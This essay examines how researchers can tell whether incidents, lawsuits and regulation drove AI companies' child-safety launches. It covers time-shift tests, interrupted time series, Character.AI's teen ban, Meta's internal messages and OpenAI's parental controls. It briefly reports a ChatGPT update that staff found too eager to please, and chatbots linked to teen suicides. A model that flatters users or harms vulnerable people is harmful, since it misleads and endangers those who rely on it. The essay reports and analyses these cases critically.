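A better test keeps the clusters and changes only how the two series line up. An analyst counts the matches between incidents and launches, then slides the whole series of incidents forward by a day, moves any that fall off the end back to the beginning, and counts again, repeating this for every possible shift. The shifted counts show how many matches to expect from incidents that cluster like the real ones but have no connection to the launches. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of time shifts in astronomy, where physicists shift the data from two gravitational-wave detectors to learn how often both would register a signal by accident.

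The p-value is the share of alignments, including the real one, that have at least as many matches as the real one. In symbols, following *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026),

*p* = (1 + *k*)/*L*,

where *L* is the number of possible alignments and *k* is the number of shifted ones that do at least as well.

In a small example, a 12-week period has incidents in weeks 2, 3 and 8 and launches in weeks 3, 4 and 9. Every launch comes one week after an incident, so there are three matches. Shifting the incidents by six weeks gives two matches, and no other shift gives more than one. The p-value is therefore 1/12, or about 0.08, which is the lowest this test can produce from 12 weeks of data.

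*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) gives a more cautious rule. With shifts of up to 182 days in either direction, the real count must be among the top 9 of 365, rather than the top 18, to pass at the 5% level. This protects against false positives but halves the test's power to detect a real association.

Liang and colleagues prove that the shift test keeps false positives close to the stated rate, but only if each series behaves the same way throughout the period and events far apart in time are nearly unrelated. AI incidents don't meet the first condition because their yearly count more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Incidents involving children, the most relevant to parental controls, also increased. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), they were few and steady until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated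 after 2022.

If incidents and launches have both become more common over time, most of each will fall in the later years. Shifting the incidents then moves many of them into early years with few launches, so fewer launches follow the shifted incidents, and the real timing looks less like chance than it should. Shifting incidents only within their own year avoids this, because each year keeps the same number of incidents.

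Allmendinger and colleagues used a similar correction to study whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before an incident of that type occurred. A company that lists many risks will have warned of some incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the harm types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. Companies had given a warning before 45% of the real incidents, the same rate as in the shuffled data, so overall they did no better than chance. But the rate for system failures was 62%, compared with 54% in the shuffled data, and the rate for harms to society, such as disinformation, was 1%, compared with 29%. The gap between the two kinds of harm was therefore much larger than chance would produce.

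Shifting incidents within a year does not control for the school calendar, because it moves September's incidents into other months. Shifting them by whole years would keep them in September, but five years of data allow only five such alignments, so the p-value could not fall below 0.2. A researcher would do better to compare each September with other Septembers, or to leave out launches tied to the school year.

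Shifting also can't correct for rules that a researcher chose after looking at the results. The only remedy is to write down beforehand what makes an incident major (for example, a lawsuit that alleges a death), which features count, whether a batch of features is one launch, and how long the window is. A researcher who already knows the famous cases can't forget them, so they should also test the rules on launches they haven't yet seen, such as those from other companies or the following year.

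### Interrupted time series

A researcher can use an interrupted time series to examine whether the number of launches per month changed after one very large incident, instead of counting launches in a window after each incident. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect in January 2005. They estimated the trend in hospital admissions for acute coronary events before the ban and extended it past January 2005 to estimate what admissions would have been without the ban. Actual admissions were about 11% below that estimate. After they adjusted for the seasons and for extra variation in the data, the plausible range was a fall of 5% to 16%.

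The regression equation, in the corrected form from the *Corrigendum to* the tutorial (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020), is

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X*ₜ + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*ₜ.

For safety features, *Y*ₜ is the number of launches in a month, *T* is the number of months since the data began, and *T*₀ is the month of the incident. *X*ₜ is 0 before the incident and 1 after it. The coefficient β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the incident, β₂ is the jump at the incident, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterward.

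Suppose companies launch 4 features a month at the start, and the rate grows by 0.1 each month. An incident in month 24 immediately adds 3 launches a month and increases the rate by a further 0.2 each month after that. By month 30, the old trend alone would give 7 launches. The equation gives 7 + 3 + (0.2 × 6) = 11.2, so the estimated effect is 4.2 launches that month.

The original equation multiplied β₃ by *T* instead of *T* − *T*₀. In this example, it would fit the same line but give a β₂ of −1.8, so a reader could conclude that launches fell at the incident when they jumped by 3.

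This method can also help to show whether an incident led to additional features or only brought forward launches that were already due. If it only brought launches forward, the monthly count should rise and later dip below the old trend, because the features launched early will be missing from later months. If it led to additional features, there should be no dip. A researcher who expects a temporary rise needs a different equation from the one above, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the equation before looking at the data.

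Companies launch too few safety features for the method to work well. The Italian data had between 600 and 1,100 admissions every month, while 24 launches a year is two a month. If companies launched 12 features in the six months before an incident and 18 in the six months after, the rate would have risen by half. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 36% of the time.

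Other events near the same date are also a problem, because the regression treats any change at *T*₀ as an effect of the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies began to disclose many more AI risks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But new European rules began to apply to large online platforms in August 2023, an American executive order on AI followed that October, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The researchers could not separate the effects of these events. A comparison group can help if the other events affected it but the incident did not.

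Abraham and colleagues used a simpler test, comparing reports of self-driving car incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, company decisions and new regulations. None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They expected nine of the events to raise the number of reports, but reports fell after four of them.

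A six-month comparison can miss a company's quick response to an incident. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, so nearly all of the six months after the crash also came after the suspension. Similarly, if a company responded to an incident by launching a safety feature within a week and then launched nothing for months, its six-month average might barely change.

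### Lead times

The delay between an incident and a launch limits what the incident could have caused. If a feature launches within days, the company must have already built it or been able to switch it on quickly. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, the company temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies, according to Stanford HAI. Turning something off takes little engineering, but linked accounts for parents and teenagers, with settings and alerts, would take much longer to design, build and test. If a company launched such accounts four days after a lawsuit, the lawsuit might explain the timing, but the company would have decided to build them earlier.

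A delay of several months between an incident and a launch gives a company time to build something new, but it also leaves time for other causes. In November 2021, Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy case against the company in Illinois. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the shutdown as an example of an incident that led to action. The settlement may well have contributed, but the order of the dates is poor evidence that it did.

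Statistical tests also work poorly when a launch comes long after the incident that prompted it. Detecting features that companies designed from scratch in response to an incident would require a window of about 180 days. With four major incidents a year, 86% of launches on random dates would fall within 180 days after at least one of them. Tests based on dates are therefore best at detecting quick restrictions and accelerated launches, and worst at detecting entirely new features, which are the strongest evidence that pressure makes products safer.

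The delay also depends on which date marks the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues dated 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents by when the harm began and the other 865 by when a database listed them. Their results held with either date, but the choice might change the results of a study with a 30-day window. In Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, the average gap between an incident and a report of it was 170 days. If a company learned of a harm in January and launched a safeguard in March, but the first news story appeared in June, a study using public dates would place the safeguard three months before the incident.

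A company can launch a safety feature in response to an incident before the incident becomes public, if it has already received a private complaint, a lawyer's letter or a reporter's request for comment. This is called anticipation, and it makes pressure look weaker than it is. Counting launches in a window after the public date misses the early ones. An interrupted time series includes them in the trend before the incident, which makes the later jump look smaller.

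Counting launches in the 30 days before each major incident, as well as the 30 days after, can help check whether companies acted before the incident became public. If launches and incidents were unrelated, both windows should contain about the same number. If companies responded to publicity, we would expect an excess only in the later window. An excess in both could mean that companies knew about the incidents early, or that incidents and launches tend to happen at the same times of year. Public dates cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a company's emails and complaint logs might show when it first heard about the harm.

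## What do companies say about their reasons, in public and in private?

The people who decide to launch a safety feature know things about their reasons that nobody can work out from the timing of events. But they explain themselves to customers, legislators and opposing lawyers, and each audience gives them a reason to prefer one explanation over another. Their statements are still evidence, especially when the company would have been unlikely to make them if they were false.

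Character.AI lets users talk with chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities. It is a useful case because it changed its product several times under pressure and gave reasons at the time.

### Character.AI's changes

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. The company introduced safety changes the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* lists a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide hotline when the software detected certain keywords, and better removal of inappropriate content, especially for minors.

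After a teenage user's death, Character.AI wrote on social media that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and pointed readers to its new safety features. The blog post describing those features did not mention the death directly, according to Firstpost's *GoT chatbot maker that led to teen's death sets up new safety* (2024). The post emphasised the company's earlier work, which Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, summarised as six months of significant investment in trust and safety.

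If the company's claim is true, it began investing six months before the suit, in April 2024, two months after Setzer died. The suit therefore did not prompt the investment, but the death might have, if the company knew about it by then. The same-day launch also suggests that engineers had built the features before Garcia filed. They may have known that a suit or a news story was coming.

On 12 December 2024, after more families had sued, Character.AI announced another set of features for teenagers. Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) lists parental controls and referrals to a suicide hotline among them. The company had already announced the referrals in October, so a researcher who counted announcements could record two launches of one feature, each soon after a lawsuit. The feature probably should not have counted as launched at all at that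 point, because reporters at Futurism tested the October pop-up and found that it rarely appeared, even when they explicitly declared suicidal intent.

The largest change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having "open-ended" chats with its characters. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that until then they could chat for two hours a day at first, and less as the deadline approached. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited "recent news reports raising questions", questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Harrison Dupré points out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the company did not mention the lawsuits or any internal safety research.

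Karandeep Anand, who had become Character.ai's chief executive in June, spoke to the reporter Rachel Metz the day before the company announced its chatbot ban for teens. Metz paraphrased him as saying that the company would eventually have imposed the ban anyway. In the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, Anand called the ban "a continuation of our general belief" in building the safest platform of its kind.

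The word "eventually" makes the first claim hard to test, because Anand was talking about the ban's origin and not its timing. If Character.AI would have imposed the same ban in 2028 without pressure, the pressure gave teenagers about three extra years of protection, and both Anand and the company's critics are right. A plan written before the regulators' questions, with a target date for ending the chats, would be good evidence for the claim.

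The public evidence mostly suggests the opposite. As recently as August, Anand had told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers made clear the characters were not real companions. Character.AI had also built a separate version of its service for minors, with its own AI model and limits on characters and topics, which it would have had little reason to do if it already planned to end their chats. Anand also explained the change by saying that the industry was still learning what long, open-ended chats do to people. New knowledge could change a company's plans without any outside pressure, but Character.AI did not publish the research that changed its mind.

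The public record doesn't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of other pressures either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating Character.AI and six other companies. California had just passed a law on how chatbots may behave toward users, and two senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity, told the BBC that it had taken "sustained pressure from the media and politicians" to make the company act. He may be right, but his charity's work is to apply such pressure, so he has a motive to say it was effective.

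### Why a costly change tells us more

Anand said Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, less than 10% of whom gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The ban therefore affected up to about 2 million users who said they were minors, plus any children who had claimed to be adults but were identified through the new age checks.

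These users may have mattered to the company out of proportion to their number. Sherwood News reported that Character.AI's younger users visited 26 times a month on average and spent 18 minutes in a typical session, compared with 13 visits of about 6 minutes for ChatGPT users. That is about 468 minutes a month against 78, or six times as much. A company that sells subscriptions and wants to show investors a growing audience has a strong reason to keep such users.

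A hotline pop-up costs very little, so a company might add one whether or not a lawsuit worried its managers. A ban on chats for minors costs more, so it is stronger evidence that managers were responding to the lawsuits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that managers would add a pop-up in a given year with probability 75% if they were responding to the lawsuits and 50% if they were ignoring them. Seeing the pop-up then multiplies the odds that they were responding by 75/50, or 1.5. If the probabilities for the ban are 10% and 1%, seeing the ban multiplies the odds by 10. A researcher who began with even odds would put the probability that managers were responding at 60% after seeing only the pop-up, or 91% after seeing only the ban.

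The calculation compares only two explanations. A costly step shows that the company had a strong reason to act, but fear of regulators or sincere concern for children could make a ban as likely as fear of lawsuits would.

The ban may also have hurt the company's business less than the user numbers suggest. Minors could still use the app to make videos and stories, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint against the company that it was "not a complete ban". Anand told an interviewer that it "wasn't a very hard decision". Continuing to let minors chat could also have led to more plaintiffs. Fortune (2026), reporting that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle several families' suits, wrote that the product changes may protect the company from further legal action.

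Anand later backed the senators' bill, according to *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*. His support would be expected if he sincerely believes minors should not use companion chatbots, but also if he wants rivals to give up those users, as his company already has.

### What a defendant risks by explaining

In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars an injured person from using safety measures the defendant took after the injury to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule applies to measures that would have made the harm less likely. The reasoning is that defendants might put off repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault.

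The rule allows a court to admit the measure for other purposes, such as impeachment, which means challenging a witness's credibility, or proving ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution if the defendant disputes them. If Garcia's federal lawsuit had gone to trial and a Character.AI executive had testified that the company could not have kept minors out of open-ended chats, her lawyers could have asked the judge to let them bring up the ban.

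Rule 407 also does not protect a company from claims by people harmed after it makes a change. Character.AI made its October 2024 changes after Setzer's death, so the rule would have limited their use in his mother's case. Lawyers for a teenager harmed in mid-2025, after the changes, could try to use them to show that the company already knew of the danger.

California's equivalent, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and does not mention product defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The jury could therefore hear that International Harvester had begun making a gearbox from a different metal after an accident.

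The judges thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a defect in place just to keep evidence from one plaintiff, because doing so would risk many more lawsuits and damage to its reputation. They therefore decided a rule of evidence by assuming that commercial pressure makes companies improve their products. Congress and the federal courts chose differently in 1997, when they extended Rule 407 to product defects.

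The difference matters because many AI companies are based in California. The Raines brought strict liability claims against OpenAI in a California state court, so a jury might hear about ChatGPT's parental controls, though it could not treat them as proof of negligence.

Neither rule prevents a company from explaining a launch in public or opposing lawyers from demanding the documents behind it. But if a company announced "we ended these chats because they were hurting children", a judge who excluded evidence of the change might still admit the statement that the product had caused harm. The statement might also encourage other families to sue. Plaintiffs' lawyers can use a change even when the company doesn't mention the plaintiffs. Meetali Jain, who represented Garcia, described the ban as part of a familiar pattern in which technology companies make "minimal product changes after harming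 scores of young people".

Reputation creates other incentives. A company can claim foresight by saying it was already working on a feature, or responsiveness by saying it listened to parents and experts. OpenAI made the first claim in its posts of August and September 2025, and Character.AI made both within two days. Citing regulators is also fairly safe, since it makes the company look cooperative without admitting anything about a particular child.

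Because of these incentives, Character.AI's silence about the lawsuits is almost no evidence of whether they influenced its decision. A careful defendant would have left them out even if they had been decisive. If the company had credited the lawsuits, that would have been strong evidence of their influence, because it would have been acting against its incentives.

### One British code, several explanations

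In 2021 several companies had to explain similar changes at about the same time. The UK's data protection regulator had introduced an Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Companies had until 2 September 2021 to comply and could be fined up to 4% of global turnover, according to the BBC's *Children's internet code*.

That summer, Facebook's Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16, and Google's YouTube chose the most private upload setting for users aged 13 to 17. TikTok asked teenagers to choose who could see their videos. Axios' *Spooked by new laws, tech doubles down on kids' privacy* (2021) described the changes as a rush to comply with the code. In its announcement, TikTok said its measures would help teenagers understand their settings.

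The companies gave legislators different accounts of the code's effect, which Wood (2024) collected in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*. Google told the UK Parliament in September 2021 that it had added protections "to comply with" the code. TikTok's Theo Bertram had said a year earlier that the code was "already changing our business operations". But another TikTok executive, Michael Beckerman, told US senators that the company had "voluntarily implemented much" of the code in the United States. In the passage Wood quotes from Facebook's submission to Parliament, the company argued for flexible rules on checking ages and did not credit the code with any change.

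Google's answer and both of TikTok's could be true. A British code has no legal force in the United States, so extending it there was voluntary even if the code was why the features existed. Each answer also suited its audience. A company loses nothing by telling Parliament that it obeyed a rule Parliament created, and American senators considering a similar law may like to hear that a company has gone further than it had to.

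The companies' praise is harder to reconcile with a lawsuit that NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Google, TikTok, Meta (Facebook's new name) and Snap, filed in 2022 to block California's version of the code.

Some companies said they had little to change. Twitter told legislators that its practices were already in line with the code, and a Snap spokesperson told Axios that many of the required measures were already in its product. Researchers can check these claims more easily than claims about motive, because they can look for the protections in old versions of the settings.

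A feature's design can also reveal a reason that the company doesn't mention. TikTok's new controls treated users aged 13 to 15 differently from those aged 16 and 17, and the code divides teenagers into the same two groups. "They clearly had this code in mind," said Phyllis Marcus, a former FTC official, in Bloomberg Government's *Social Platforms Feel Policy Pressure on Teen Privacy Controls* (2021). The match suggests that the code influenced TikTok, but TikTok was already using 16 as the minimum age for sending direct messages.

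Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who championed the code, told Tech Monitor that the companies "might not like to say so in public" but that the changes were all responses to it. She asked why else three global companies would make similar announcements in the weeks before the deadline. But the companies may also have been copying rivals or responding to Congress, which was considering bills on teenagers' privacy that year. Wood wrote to 50 companies for information about the changes they had made, but only eight replied, with limited information.

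### Records from inside a company

Records of a company's reasons are most useful if they date from before anybody needed to defend the launch. Launch plans are the best example. If managers bring a launch forward after a lawsuit, the gap between the old and new dates is a direct estimate of how much the suit changed the timing. It's probably an underestimate, because software projects often run late and the feature might have missed its original date. A budget or staffing request from before the suit would also show that the company meant to build the feature and wasn't just discussing it.

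Emails and internal messages often give reasons, which schedules rarely do, and employees usually write them around the time of the decision. But employees write to persuade each other. An engineer who has wanted parental controls for years may cite a new lawsuit because that argument is most likely to convince the boss. The email would then show how the engineer argued for the feature, but the boss may have approved it for another reason.

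Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a press release but weaker than a good document written at the time. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying, and opposing lawyers can question them about gaps in their story. But they testify months or years later, after their own lawyers have prepared them and when they know which explanation helps their side.

Accounts from former staff vary the most. Former employees may speak more freely, but they may also have grievances, and most saw only part of what happened. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. A member of such a team can describe the workload and the messages, but she can't say why managers chose a launch date unless she also attended the meetings where they set it.

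Accounts from many employees are harder to dismiss. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a November 2025 investigation. They reported that people returned to ChatGPT more often in tests of a spring 2025 update. Staff who checked the model's manner found it too eager to please, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days, after users complained.

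The reporters also described an internal announcement from that October in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned of intense competition and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The announcement was written at the time, while much of the account of the spring update relies on employees' memories. Together they are evidence that customers pushed OpenAI in both directions, because complaints helped get the update withdrawn quickly, but the wish to keep people coming back had favored releasing it. This evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI launched any particular safety feature.

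### Meta's chatbots in New Mexico

The most detailed internal record about parental controls for chatbots comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused the company of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions on Facebook and Instagram. A court filing made public in January 2026, shortly before the trial, contains internal emails and messages that the state obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

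According to a Reuters report carried by DZRH, the state alleged that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg," had rejected its safety staff's advice and refused to put reasonable limits on its chatbots' conversations with children. This is one side's accusation, and the documents themselves are more limited. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message in which a Meta employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". The employee added that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted and had attributed the decision to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

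Storyboard18 reports other exchanges, from March 2024, that suggest Zuckerberg opposed parental controls. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing. They are good evidence that employees asked for the controls and believed he had refused. They are weaker evidence that he did refuse, and weaker still about his reasons, because a manager who dislikes an idea may claim that the boss has already decided against it. Meta rejected the state's account and said the documents give a "flawed and inaccurate picture", according to Gairola (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens*.

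A jury later found that Meta had broken consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The verdict does not establish that Zuckerberg personally blocked parental controls for chatbots, though a news story that put the verdict next to the messages could easily give that impression.

Even with these limits, the messages help explain the timing of Meta's parental controls. By October 2025, Meta had announced that parents would be able to stop their children from chatting with its AI characters starting in early 2026. If employees were already asking for such controls in March 2024, the idea was at least 19 months old. Turning off a chatbot requires no advance in AI, so Meta was probably not waiting for better technology. It is more likely that the company's leaders did not want the controls in 2024 and had changed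 their minds by late 2025.

The messages don't show what changed their minds. In the meantime, Reuters published Meta's internal guidelines, which allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, the FTC began its investigation, and OpenAI launched its own parental controls. Messages from September 2025 would be more useful than those from March 2024, but the state had less reason to look for them because its case depended on what Meta had failed to do.

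### How lawyers shape the record

Lawyers choose documents to win cases. Suppose Meta's staff wrote 1,000 messages about parental controls, of which 50 describe resistance from senior managers, and the state's lawyers quote ten. All ten might come from the 50. Even one authentic message can show that some managers resisted, but a reader who thought the ten were typical would conclude that nearly all managers had. Meta's spokesperson complained about this kind of selection. The company can respond by filing the messages that the state left out, and if it doesn't, its complaint is less convincing.

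Defendants also influence which records come out, by resisting requests for them. New Mexico accused Meta of refusing to hand over all its records about AI chatbots. It also accused Meta of opposing testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher who had claimed that company lawyers interfered with research on young users' safety. Meta replied that the material was irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order, according to *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

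Settlements keep other records private. Because Character.AI settled with the families, the public is less likely to see its launch plans or hear Anand explain the ban under oath. The available documents come disproportionately from companies that fought their cases, and those companies may respond to lawsuits differently from companies that settle.

After its trial, New Mexico asked for a monitor, paid for by Meta, who could investigate the company's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish regular findings for at least five years (Fortune, 2026). This would produce a less selective record, because a monitor could follow a feature from proposal to launch and would have no need to pick out the most embarrassing messages. Meta objected that the state's demands as a whole would infringe on parents' rights and free expression.

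The best records of a lawsuit's influence may never become public, even if the case goes to trial. When executives ask their lawyers whether to speed up a feature because of a pending suit, attorney-client privilege usually protects the conversation. It does not protect a product manager's email about user complaints. Anyone relying on documents from discovery will therefore tend to underestimate how often lawsuits affected a decision and overestimate the influence of everything that employees discussed without a lawyer.

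## Did the Raine lawsuit produce ChatGPT's parental controls?

The public record suggests that pressure probably brought forward the launch of ChatGPT's parental controls but probably didn't create the feature. Both conclusions depend heavily on judgment. OpenAI has not published its schedule for building the controls, so the lawsuit's effect has to be inferred from that record. Political scientists call this process tracing. They work out what evidence each explanation of a single case would have left behind, then check which evidence exists.

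### August to October 2025

| Date | Event | Days from the suit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks | 22 before |
| 18 August | Texas begins investigating Character.AI and Meta | 8 before |
| 25 August | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies | 1 before |
| 26 August | The Raines sue; OpenAI promises parental controls "soon" | 0 |
| 2 September | OpenAI publishes a 120-day plan, with controls due within a month | 7 after |
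| 5 September | California and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI | 10 after |
| 11 September | The FTC orders seven companies to provide information | 16 after |
| 16 September | Senate hearing; OpenAI announces a version of ChatGPT for under-18s | 21 after |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls | 34 after |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | 48 after |

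The break reminders show that OpenAI was working on users' wellbeing before the Raines sued. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was gathering advisers on mental health and youth development. It did not mention parental controls.

Officials were already worried about children and chatbots, but OpenAI was not their main target. Texas was investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misled children with supposed mental health services, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. Forty-four attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI and other companies, but they were reacting to internal Meta documents about sexualised role-play with children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti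 Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025).

On the day of the suit, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more about users in distress "after our next major update", but had decided to speak sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later, it added that earlier that year it "began building" more ways for families to use ChatGPT together. Its new plan covered 120 days, ending on 31 December.

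Most official actions came after OpenAI promised to launch the controls within a month, so they can't have caused that promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are a partial exception, because they could have raised children's safety with OpenAI in private well before they wrote that the recent deaths were "unacceptable", a phrase quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The Associated Press' *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that they had spent months reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure its business, and had met its lawyers earlier in the week they wrote. When OpenAI launched the controls, it credited both offices with helping to inform its approach.

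The FTC had less immediate power over the product. It issued its orders on 11 September (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*) as part of a study, not an enforcement action (Ticong, 2025, *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids’ AI Chatbot Exposure*). Still, having to describe its protections to a regulator gives a company a reason to have some in place.

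The Senate hearing probably affected the timing of OpenAI's announcements. Adam's father, Matthew, testified on 16 September, and OpenAI announced its plans for under-18s the same day, according to a statement from Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group that criticised the plans. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three OpenAI posts about teenagers within two weeks.

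SB 243 was close to passing on 9 September, according to LexisNexis (2025). The bill would let people sue over harm from companion chatbots, and technology groups preferred it to a broader bill, AB 1064. OpenAI had reason to expect a law, but no such law was in force when it launched the controls.

### Four tests

Evidence is useful in process tracing if it's more likely to exist under one explanation than another. In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four tests, which differ in how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence and from not finding it.

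OpenAI did not mention parental controls on 4 August. This slightly favors the view that the company had not started on them, but it is weak evidence (a "straw in the wind") because companies often keep unfinished features to themselves.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to pass. The explanation that the lawsuit produced the controls passes only if OpenAI started building them after it knew that a suit was likely. A design document from the previous winter would rule the explanation out. Finding no earlier work in the company's files would support it a little, but OpenAI might have started in late August for some other reason.

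A smoking gun is evidence that would almost never exist if the explanation were false. An email from 27 August telling engineers to drop other projects and finish the controls because of the Raines would be a smoking gun that the lawsuit affected the timing. Not finding such an email would be only weak evidence against that effect, because a manager could have given the same instruction in a meeting.

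Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Two reliable schedules for the parental controls, one from just before OpenAI learned of the lawsuit and one from just after, would come close to meeting that standard.

We can express the same ideas in numbers with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier comparison of Character.AI's pop-up and its ban:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

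The prior and posterior odds are the odds that an explanation is true before and after we consider the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the four tests differ.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
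|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 0.05 |

Nothing in the public record both confirms one explanation for the parental controls and rules out the others. At most one piece of evidence strongly supports an explanation, and most of the evidence is weak, so our conclusion depends heavily on how likely we thought it was, before looking at the evidence, that the lawsuit produced the controls.

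### Would the controls have existed anyway?

The main evidence on whether the suit prompted the controls is OpenAI's statement that it "began building" family features earlier in the year. Suppose there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would write this if the controls were already under way, and a 30% chance if the suit had prompted them, perhaps by stretching some vaguer project to cover them. If we began with even odds that the suit prompted the controls, the odds are now 3 to 8, or a probability of about 27%.

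The 30% could easily be too low, because the statement commits OpenAI to very little. In a September post, "earlier this year" could mean any time from January onward, including the months after Adam's death in April. "More ways for families to use ChatGPT together" could also describe something other than parental controls. OpenAI used "earlier this year" about its council of expert advisers too, but it had mentioned that group in a post on 4 August. No such earlier post mentions the family features. Somebody who thinks OpenAI was 60% likely to write the sentence even if the suit had created the controls should put the odds that it did at 3 to 4, or 43%.

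The lawsuit is less likely to be where OpenAI got the idea for parental controls, because other companies already had them. Character.AI had introduced similar controls in March, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* notes, and Meta already offered parental controls on teenagers' accounts.

But ChatGPT had by then been available for nearly three years without parental controls. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Matthew Raine (2025) described a "complete lack of parental controls" when Adam was using it. Since OpenAI had gone that long without an obvious feature, it might have gone longer. Someone persuaded by this could reasonably start with odds of 3 to 1 that the lawsuit produced the controls. The weaker reading of OpenAI's statement would then lower the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%.

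Even if OpenAI started work on the controls in May or June, an incident could still have prompted it. The company might have been responding to Adam's death, if it knew of it, or to other users in distress. The lawsuit would then have had no part in the feature's origin.

### Would they have come later?

The timing of the launch is better evidence that the lawsuit hurried the controls. Suppose OpenAI had a 60% chance of launching them within 34 days of the suit if the suit hurried them. If the suit made no difference, suppose the launch was equally likely to fall on any day in the following year. The chance of a launch within 34 days would then be 34/365, or roughly 10%. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, which turns even odds into 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

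That 10% depends on a guess about OpenAI's plans. If the company had always meant to launch by the end of 2025, the controls would have come within 127 days of the suit, and the chance of a launch in the first 34 days would be about 27%. If we round that to 30%, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 67%.

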